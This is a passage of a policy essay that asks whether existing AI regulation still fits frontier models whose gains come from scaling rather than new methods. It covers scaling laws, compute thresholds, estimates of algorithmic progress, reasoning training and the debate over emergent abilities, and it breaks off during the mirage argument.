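# How much regulatory precedent transfers when AI capability gains come from scale rather than new methods

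## What is the argument that a bigger model is the same technology?

Regulatory precedent is the statutes, agency powers, court rulings and regulatory tests that already exist when a new product appears. A precedent transfers when it applies to the new product and still does what lawmakers meant it to do. But a rule may cover a product on paper without doing anything about the harm that worries people.

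With each new generation of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, a legislature or agency can rely on existing law or write something new. The choice depends partly on what the developers changed. If they scaled the model, meaning they used more computing power, data or parameters but otherwise kept the same methods, it looks like a larger version of a familiar product. If they changed the methods, that resemblance is harder to rely on.

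### What goes into a model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large arithmetic formula arranged in layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter, and a leading model has billions or trillions of them. These numbers start out random. In the main stage of training, pre-training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds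 of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers choose a language model's training text, network layout and learning procedure, but they do not write in its facts or skills. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with a car, which engineers can more or less explain from its parts. People discover what a language model can do only by testing it once it is finished.

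Training compute measures the size of a training run as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. That is about 170 times Chinchilla's training compute.

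### What a scaling law says

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's prediction error, its loss, falls as these inputs grow. For compute it has the form

L(C) = floor + a·C^(−α)

where C is training compute and a and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from many smaller runs. The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can always guess the next word of a human text. The best-known early version, from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had no floor. Later researchers added one because the curve then fitted better, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts.

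The exponent α is small, and this is the part that surprises people. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, put it at one sixth when developers divide their compute well between a larger network and more text. Their reasoning is that the error has one part that shrinks as N^(−1/3) and another that shrinks as D^(−1/3). Ten times the compute, split evenly, buys about 3.16 times as much of each, and both parts then shrink by a factor of 10^(−1/6), or 0.68. Fitting the formula to the Chinchilla results, they get a = 1710 and a floor of 1.76, which gives these values:

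| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Average probability on the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.171 | 1.93 | 14.5% |
| 10^25 | 0.117 | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| 10^26 | 0.079 | 1.84 | 15.9% |

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The last column gives the same information as a geometric average, which is easier to interpret. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 32 per cent of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes 64 times the compute. All three rows assume more compute than Chinchilla's training used, so they illustrate the shape of the curve rather than forecast the loss of any actual model.

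The 2022 Chinchilla scaling results have held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts behind them and found that the main conclusions held despite sizable errors. But scaling laws are less general than the word "law" suggests. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes them as regularities that hold within one experimental family, as long as the network design, data mix and training algorithm stay comparable, and that can fail when a new bottleneck appears.

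Better engineering and a bigger computer can look the same on a plot of loss, which makes it hard to draw a clean line between scale and method. Liu and Gore hypothesize that improvements to the recipe change the coefficient a but not the exponent α. If α is one sixth, a 10 per cent cut in a lowers the loss as much as 1.9 times the compute would.

### Same method, same function, same risk

"The same technology" can mean at least three things. Two models share a method if their developers used the same network design and training procedure and changed only the scale. They share a function if people use them for the same purposes. They share a risk if they can cause the same kinds of harm, with similar likelihood and severity.

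Systems that a customer might see as versions of one product can pose very different risks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that made an early case for regulating frontier models separately, sorts hypothetical systems into four classes of risk. Three of its four examples are a "general-purpose personal assistant". One reads and synthesises scientific literature about as well as a person. Another can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccines. The most dangerous can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. The paper puts each assistant in a different class and recommends keeping the most dangerous one off the market.

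Suppose a developer trains a successor to its model with the same methods and a hundred times the compute, sells it as the same assistant, and later discovers that it can give a novice effective help with a pathogen. A rule that applies to a method, such as one listing a particular network design, covers both models or neither. If a rule instead applies to a function, such as a safety requirement for software that advises hospital doctors, it covers both models once a hospital uses them, and it may still work well for that purpose.

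Rules based on risk work differently. The US Federal Select Agent Program covers certain pathogens and toxins because they are dangerous, and it requires most people who hold them to register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. A similar rule for AI could cover a new model but not its predecessor, even if both were built with the same method. Anderljung and colleagues quote a definition from Toby Shevlane and colleagues that goes further. It counts a model close to the best of its day as frontier if it differs from others in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities, so a difference in scale alone is enough for such a model.

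### The continuity argument, step by step

Set out as steps, the argument that existing rules still fit runs as follows.

1. Recent models are better than older ones because developers scaled them, with the recipe otherwise unchanged.
2. Scaling changes how well a model does things, which is a difference of degree. It does not make a different kind of product.
3. Existing law deals adequately with the older models.
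4. Existing law therefore deals adequately with the newer ones, and anyone who wants special rules has to show what has changed in kind.

Scaling research gives this argument real support. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) summarises evidence that loss falls along a simple curve over many orders of magnitude in parameters, data and compute. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. This evidence would nearly settle the question if regulators were concerned with prediction error, but their concerns lie elsewhere.

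Regulators care about function and risk, but the argument starts from the fact that the method is the same. To reach a conclusion about function and risk, it also needs the claim that scaling changes only degree, and a smooth loss curve does not establish that. A move from 14.5 to 15.9 per cent does not show whether the model has become able to break into a hospital's network. Zhao points out that loss can fall smoothly while a pass-or-fail score changes abruptly, and that a better average can hide rare and serious failures. Researchers dispute how often abilities appear suddenly with scale. But CSET quotes the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in ...", and where such changes occur, scaling has produced a difference of kind.

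The claim that scaling explains the gains is also open to challenge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, including new ways of training models to reason, and from using more computation when models run.

The easiest assumption to overlook in this argument is that existing law dealt adequately with the older models. If it didn't, the gap remains even if every gain came from scale. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make roughly this objection in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They borrow from the idea of technical debt, which programmers take on when they ship hasty code that is harder to build on later. Regulatory debt builds up when governments apply laws written for other purposes and industries to new technologies. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States never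 properly regulated the markets around AI, such as search, app stores and the trade in personal data, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency.

Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, published by the Foundation for Economic Education in October 2026, gives the opposite advice, and its title states the practical conclusion of the continuity argument. One can reach that conclusion without any view on scaling, for instance from a general preference for testing old laws before passing new ones, in which case the steps above matter much less.

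### The 2023 case for separate rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They expected scale to account for a significant fraction of future progress and agreed that overall performance had tended to improve smoothly.

They disagreed with the continuity argument about particular abilities, which they wrote can improve quite suddenly in large general-purpose models. Their examples included unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They responded to the objection that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring by arguing that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, as with how often a self-driving car crashes.

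Sudden improvement was one difficulty. Another was that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. Abilities also appear after release, when users find better ways to phrase a request, train the model further on their own data or connect it to other software. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, had improved its results. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it.

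Anderljung and colleagues called this the unexpected capabilities problem and added two more. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because users keep finding ways around them, and copies of models spread. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the parameters to researchers on application, and within a week people had posted them on public websites in breach of the terms. Together, these problems make it hard to regulate AI by where people use it, such as in hospitals or power stations. Someone who misuses a dangerous ability may not work in any regulated sector, and by the time anyone notices, copies of the model may be impossible to recall. They concluded that rules should apply from development onwards, and proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and enforcement that could include licences for releasing or even training a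 model.

They hedged their case. They did not think any general-purpose model of the time had abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and they thought licensing the models of 2023 could impose excessive burdens. They worried that premature rules would become hard to change and that regulation could strengthen the leading companies. They also noted that someone who deliberately builds a narrow model to design toxins should already fall under various laws, and is easier to hold liable because the intention is plain.

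Some of what they treated as a future possibility has since happened. They suggested exempting models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that perhaps no model had reached at the time and that the largest training runs have probably now passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers have released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This supports the worry about dangerous abilities but does not show whether scale produced them.

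### Precedent comes in parts

Existing law has at least four parts, and any one of them could transfer even if the others do not. People on both sides tend to speak of it as one thing that either fits or does not.

General liability law holds people responsible for harm they cause. It does not depend on any definition of AI, so it applies to a larger model as readily as to a small one. But a case may be harder to prove against a developer who neither intended nor knew of a dangerous ability than against one who set out to build a weapon. Liability also mostly applies after harm has occurred, and Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with harms so serious that remedies after the fact would be insufficient.

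Sector rules govern particular uses, such as medicine, lending or aviation, so they transfer well when the function stays the same. They do not cover a general-purpose model, whatever its size, when it is used at home for something outside the regulated sectors.

Some agencies can stop a product before it reaches the public. Drug makers need approval before they sell, and in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights. An agency has this power only over products in a category that a statute names. Showing that a new AI model resembles the last one doesn't bring it under the agency's power if the last one was outside the category too.

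Numerical triggers bring a rule into force when some quantity passes a stated number. For AI, several laws now use some form of compute trigger. It fits the scaling story best because it measures what scaling increases, and a developer can usually work out the figure before training starts. But a trigger can stop serving its purpose even while it applies as written, because algorithmic efficiency improves and the same number of FLOP produces more capability each year. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested a threshold that falls by formula, much as American statutes adjust sums of money for inflation.

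How much regulatory precedent carries over to a new generation of models depends on facts that can't be derived from the scaling formula. One is whether recent gains came from scale or from changes in method. Another is whether dangerous abilities emerge gradually enough as models grow for regulators to see them coming. It also matters whether courts and agencies kept applying old rules to earlier products that changed only in size or strength. For AI itself, we need to know what liability law, sector rules and agency powers cover today, and what happens when officials apply them to a frontier model. If a compute threshold is meant to cover what older law cannot, we also need to know whether a FLOP count identifies the models that are in fact dangerous.

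## Have recent gains come from scale or from new methods?

Until about 2023, gains came mostly from scale. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pre-training scaling. OpenAI made much of its progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 by increasing pre-training a million-fold and changing little else. GPT-4.5 increased pre-training another tenfold, but OpenAI soon retired the model. By then the leading developers had turned to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good answers.

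A 2026 model may be better than its predecessor because its developer spent more compute on pre-training, found a more efficient algorithm, collected better data or did more post-training. The model may also compute for longer before it answers, or work with better tools. Researchers have tried to measure how much each factor contributes, with very uneven success.

### Splitting the gains between compute and everything else

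Researchers usually measure an improvement in methods by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with a fifth of the compute the old one needed, algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this to the whole field. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Then they fitted

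C = k·ln(F) + b

where C is a model's ability, F its training compute in FLOP, k the ability that extra compute buys, and b everything else. Estimating k takes models that share a recipe and differ only in size. They had enough data for three such families, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, and the average k was 0.168. Ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year and b by about 0.30. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

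These figures imply that improvements other than training compute supplied roughly 0.30 of the 0.55 units, a little over half. The remaining 0.25 would take about 4.5 times as much compute every year, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that pre-training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. But the split depends heavily on which LLaMA family k comes from. Across the three families, b adds between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or from under a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

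The term b is also a residual that includes the effects of better algorithms, better data and post-training. It also includes the effect of the extra computation some models use during the test, because F counts only training computation.

### How fast recipes improve

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency run from about 1.6 times to 60 times, largely because researchers are measuring different things.

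The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability, and how fast that minimum falls. This describes developers who are catching up more than those at the frontier. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and the saving looks enormous if the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute.

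*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to investigate an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Switching off that period's innovations in a small network showed a total gain of less than tenfold. Most of the rest appeared only as the experiments were scaled up. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute to reach a loose error target than the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. For a stricter target, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, switching to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text gave another 3.7-fold. Together these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

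That is a long extrapolation, since the study's largest networks had only 29 million parameters. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

From 2019 on, the comparison is between Transformer recipes, and data seems to matter more than the recipe. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using combinations of published recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data matters more, citing among other evidence developers' move from raw web pages to heavily filtered and machine-written text.

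The separate gains don't fully multiply when combined. Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors gives about 44, but the 2025 recipe on the 2025 text was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on the 2019 text. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern. Their combined changes were worth 7.9 times, against the 21.7 predicted from the separate results. Patel and Han also stopped at 10^19 FLOP, about one ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest runs, and they suspect that big models gain less from careful filtering than small ones do.

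| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Small training experiments, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1× | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 1–50×) | Benchmark scores and estimated training compute |
| MIRI | about 60× | Cheapest model so far at each level of ability |

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the benchmark study, reviews this literature and estimates a gain of a factor of about 10 a year, including post-training. His 80 per cent interval runs from 2 to 50, and he says his estimate might change from one day to the next. It is hard for outsiders to do better because developers rarely publish training compute, benchmarks stop being useful within a couple of years, and statistical models that treat every company's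 training recipe as equally good at any given date are plainly wrong.

Pre-training recipes are still improving. Magic, which builds AI for programming, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its model used about a fiftieth of the compute of the Chinese base model DeepSeek V4 Pro and matched its prediction error on text that neither model was trained on.

### Reasoning training

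OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. To train such a model, a developer gives it problems whose answers a computer can check and lets it write out long attempts. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like those that reached a correct answer more likely.

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published a joint essay on how reasoning training had affected compute as a measure of ability. They compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 at its highest effort setting. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a standard set of competition problems. They guessed that the reasoning training had used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and argued that the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had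 spent that compute on more pre-training. The scaling formula supports this argument, since with Liu and Gore's exponent of one sixth, 10 per cent more compute removes only 1.6 per cent of the error above the floor.

According to a note in the paper, o1-high may not have been built on GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published how much compute it took. The comparison also mixes two causes, because o1-high had the extra training and uses far more computation on each answer.

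Their second example does not require guessing which base model was used. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a model it had already pre-trained. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

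On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1-high scores 2.28. With k at 0.168, a developer using the old method would have needed about 20 times the training compute to match that gain, or between 13 and 70 times depending on the LLaMA family. A separate Epoch AI estimate equates the gain from early reasoning models to roughly 10 times the compute. Both estimates are large for a single change of method.

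According to the joint essay, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, or roughly 250 to 10,000 times a year. Growth that fast is only possible from a small base. If reasoning training starts with a tenth of the compute used for pre-training, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, and from then on they compete for the same chips. The rate therefore describes a period of catching up in 2024 and 2025 and shouldn't be projected beyond it.

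OpenAI's models in that period come close to a natural experiment. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) is consistent with this, attributing the reduction to better marginal returns from post-training a smaller model. Even so, OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

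Progress also seems to have sped up around this time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and links this to reasoning models and the turn to reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't quite fit that explanation, since OpenAI announced o1 five months later. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar detection method on simulated data with no speed-up, it still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average.

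### Longer answers and better tools

Inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers, is easier to study because anyone with access can run the same model at different settings. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted accuracy on AIME problems against both training compute and compute per answer. Ord read from the charts that 100 times more compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. He estimated that, at those rates, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the training compute.

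Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers were thin evidence for Ord's conclusion, and that better algorithms had more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. Epoch AI accepted Ord's main observation that reinforcement learning improves performance largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. o1's gain is therefore hard to divide between training and inference, because extra thinking time achieves much less without the training, and much of the training is wasted without the extra thinking time.

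The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability then falls quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to answer roughly 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard maths benchmark. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to answer the same share, and even at its higher price per token the work cost about a third as much. A gain that seems to come from brute computation one year can come from better methods the next. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

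Tools add ability with no further training. The joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind cites Claude Code, in which Anthropic gives its model access to files, databases and other software. It also shows that OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use tools. Evaluators can measure the effect by running the same model with and without tools, but it varies so much by task that a single figure for tools' share of recent gains would mean little.

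Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, citing inference, tools and the compression of models onto small devices. This is right if it means that training compute doesn't predict capability exactly. But training still matters, because thinking time and tools multiply what a model can already do, and a weak model gains little from either.

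### What developers did in 2026

GPT-4o, o1 and R1-Zero are now several generations old. Outsiders mostly have to infer the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning in their successors, because developers publish too little to calculate it.

Pre-training takes about 6N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses 8N, because the model takes 2N to write each token and another 6N to learn from it. The calculation also needs the number of tokens the model writes during training, which is missing. A split by money would also differ from a split by FLOP. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, so each FLOP of reinforcement learning costs more.

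The maker of the coding tool Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The article extends this to the frontier laboratories generally, but one coding model can't establish that. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests a smaller share for reinforcement learning, based on small models. Its scaling law, fitted to both stages, puts the best share at about 20 per cent for models with 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for models with 680 million. The share rises with the budget, but those models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the resources now needed for full post-training with those needed for pre-training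 at the beginning of 2023, when pre-training was moving out of reach of most research groups.

Pre-training has not stalled. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction error of its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took this as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory that the error keeps falling. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's curve, which is also falling. He cautions that prediction error leaves out what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

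A falling curve does not show that the runs are getting bigger. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The largest runs had probably passed that figure in 2025, so Anthropic has kept several models at or near the frontier without the largest runs. There may be exceptions. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an outside guess that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud were the first models large enough to use 10^27 FLOP of pre-training well.

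### Why scale and method are hard to separate

Reasoning training was a new method in 2024, and developers have scaled it since. Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the earlier Composer, on the same pre-trained base. That counts as scaling, even though pre-training compute did not change.

New methods also change how much additional compute improves a model. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, so the 2017 invention kept producing gains for years as runs got larger. They show that this makes it hard to separate gains due to methods from gains due to scale. A series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing after the first step when measured against ordinary Transformers.

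New methods also depend on scale. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Millidge explains that reinforcement learning only works once a model is good enough to succeed sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Patel and Han measured the compute saved by better recipes, but suggest that the recipes' main value was making larger runs possible, since training tends to break down as networks grow.

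Scale and method roughly multiply each other's effects, so a gain can't be cleanly divided between them. Still, if developers had kept the same methods and only bought more chips, models would have improved much less in 2024 and 2025 than they did.

### Caputo and the pretraining paradigm

In January 2025, Caputo (2025) identified a legal problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argued that nearly every major rule for frontier AI, in force or in draft, assumed that larger pre-training runs were the main source of new capability, which he called the pretraining paradigm. The European Union's compute trigger and American controls on exports of advanced chips both depend on this assumption. The assumption suited regulators because big runs need scarce chips and a great deal of power, which officials can track. Scaling laws also gave them a rough idea of what the next model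 would be like, and they had only a handful of companies to watch.

According to press reports in late 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large training runs, and some prominent researchers thought good training text was running out. Caputo asked what would follow if there were a "pretraining frontier", a ceiling on what pre-training alone could achieve with the resources available. More companies would reach it, chips would become easier to get, and the industry would become less concentrated. Rules that relied on monitoring a few large chip buyers would then become less effective.

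Through 2025, OpenAI's main gains came from post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Bob McGrew, formerly the company's head of research, attributed the pause in pre-training to the easier gains then available from reasoning. He expected pre-training to resume once those gains diminished. The 2026 curves from OpenAI and Anthropic support that expectation and are hard to reconcile with a ceiling on pre-training gains.

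The industry also has not spread out in the way a ceiling would imply. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. Caputo had allowed for this in a section on a possible return to scale, where he expected companies to look for new things to scale, such as inference and machine-written training data, because predictable returns favour whoever has the most chips. That forecast has held up better than the ceiling. Laws aimed at companies with huge amounts of compute still cover the leading developers, but inferring a model's ability from the size of its training run has lost much of its basis. The later sections on compute triggers discuss how this affects particular thresholds.

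### What remains of the first step

The continuity argument's original premise, that newer models are better because developers scaled them and otherwise left the training recipe alone, is roughly true up to 2023. It is false for the first reasoning models, and the gains of 2026 come from a combination of larger runs, better recipes and much more reinforcement learning.

A weaker version of the argument is that since 2024 developers have mostly been scaling a broader recipe that everyone in the field knows about, so this year's model is last year's with more of everything. That is a reasonable description of Composer 1.5, and it may be enough for a rule about function, such as one for software that advises doctors. But this version loses the evidence that made the original claim attractive, because the smooth, predictable curves describe pre-training. As Kaplan points out, they leave out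 the stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code. A regulator who knows how much bigger the next model is will therefore know less about what it can do than the scaling laws once suggested.

Opponents of the argument can't claim too much from this either, because a new method does not by itself make a new kind of product. o1 answered the same kinds of questions as GPT-4o, for the same customers, and got more of them right. Whether it also posed a new kind of risk depends on which abilities came with the higher scores and whether they arrived gradually or all at once.

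## Do models gain abilities suddenly as they grow?

In 2022 researchers published the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), a collection of test tasks for language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), 450 people compiled 204 tasks. Larger models did steadily better on many of them. On others, scores stayed near zero through several model sizes and then rose sharply, which the researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour.

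Later that year Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered such cases from BIG-bench and other published work. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They adapted the idea from Steinhardt and traced it to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". On a graph of score against training compute, the curve for an emergent ability looks flat at the level of random guessing up to some critical size, then climbs well above it.

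### What the 2022 survey found

Wei and colleagues compared models within six families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and an early Anthropic model. The smallest had 2.1 million parameters and the largest, a version of PaLM, had 540 billion. In most tests the model saw a few solved examples and then a new question, with no further training. The evidence is therefore about pre-training scale, at levels of compute that are small by current standards. Training the largest PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of 10^26.

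The table gives some of the points at which scores rose above chance. The last column compares the compute of the model at each point with that of the next smaller model in the same family, using figures from the survey's appendix.

| Test | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Step up from next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.9× |
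| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14× |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14× |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | about 40× |
| Word in Context, on the meanings of words | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9× |

The last column matters because some of these jumps are measured between just two models of very different sizes. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so the score on TruthfulQA may have risen steadily across that gap. Three-digit arithmetic is better evidence of a sudden jump, since the change came within a doubling of compute. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that any curve might look smooth with enough model sizes. He replied that developers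 don't train that many sizes, and that the flat part of the curve still wouldn't show that a rise was coming.

The survey classifies 210 BIG-bench tasks, which two contributors sorted by hand. Performance was "smoothly increasing" on 58 tasks and emergent on 67. Of the emergent tasks, 25 first appeared with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. No model beat guessing on another 45 tasks, and the remaining 40 were too noisy to classify or fitted no pattern. The sorting required judgement about what counts as near-random performance. The type of task did not offer much guidance about which abilities would be emergent. Analogical reasoning had one of the highest shares of emergent tasks and mathematics a fairly low one, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples of emergence.

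Wei and colleagues thought the tasks that no model could yet do were the most likely to emerge next, as Word in Context already had. When GPT-3 failed that task at 175 billion parameters, its developers suspected the network design or the training objective and suggested a different kind of model. PaLM later passed without that redesign. This case gives regulators reason to be cautious about taking comfort from a failed test, since GPT-3's own developers misread the failure.

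The size at which an ability appears varies between models, so size alone doesn't explain it. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both larger and trained with more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. One group found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at around 100 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

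### How a steady gain turns into a jump

The best-known challenge came the next year, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) at Stanford proposed that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their argument starts from a smooth scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls steadily as the model grows. The probability of getting a token right is then

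p = e^(−loss)

and it rises steadily too. Suppose also that the answer is L tokens long and the examiner gives a mark only if every token is right, a rule known as exact match. If the errors are independent of one another, the score is about p^L. An examiner who instead counts wrong tokens gets about L × (1 − p), which changes in step with p. For an answer of ten tokens the two methods give these results:

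| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens in ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The largest improvement in the table is the first, which cuts errors per answer from five to two, yet exact match rises only from 0.1 to 11 per cent. The last step removes only half an error per answer but adds 25 points. Anyone who plotted only the last column would see a model that could not do the task and then, a little later, mostly could.

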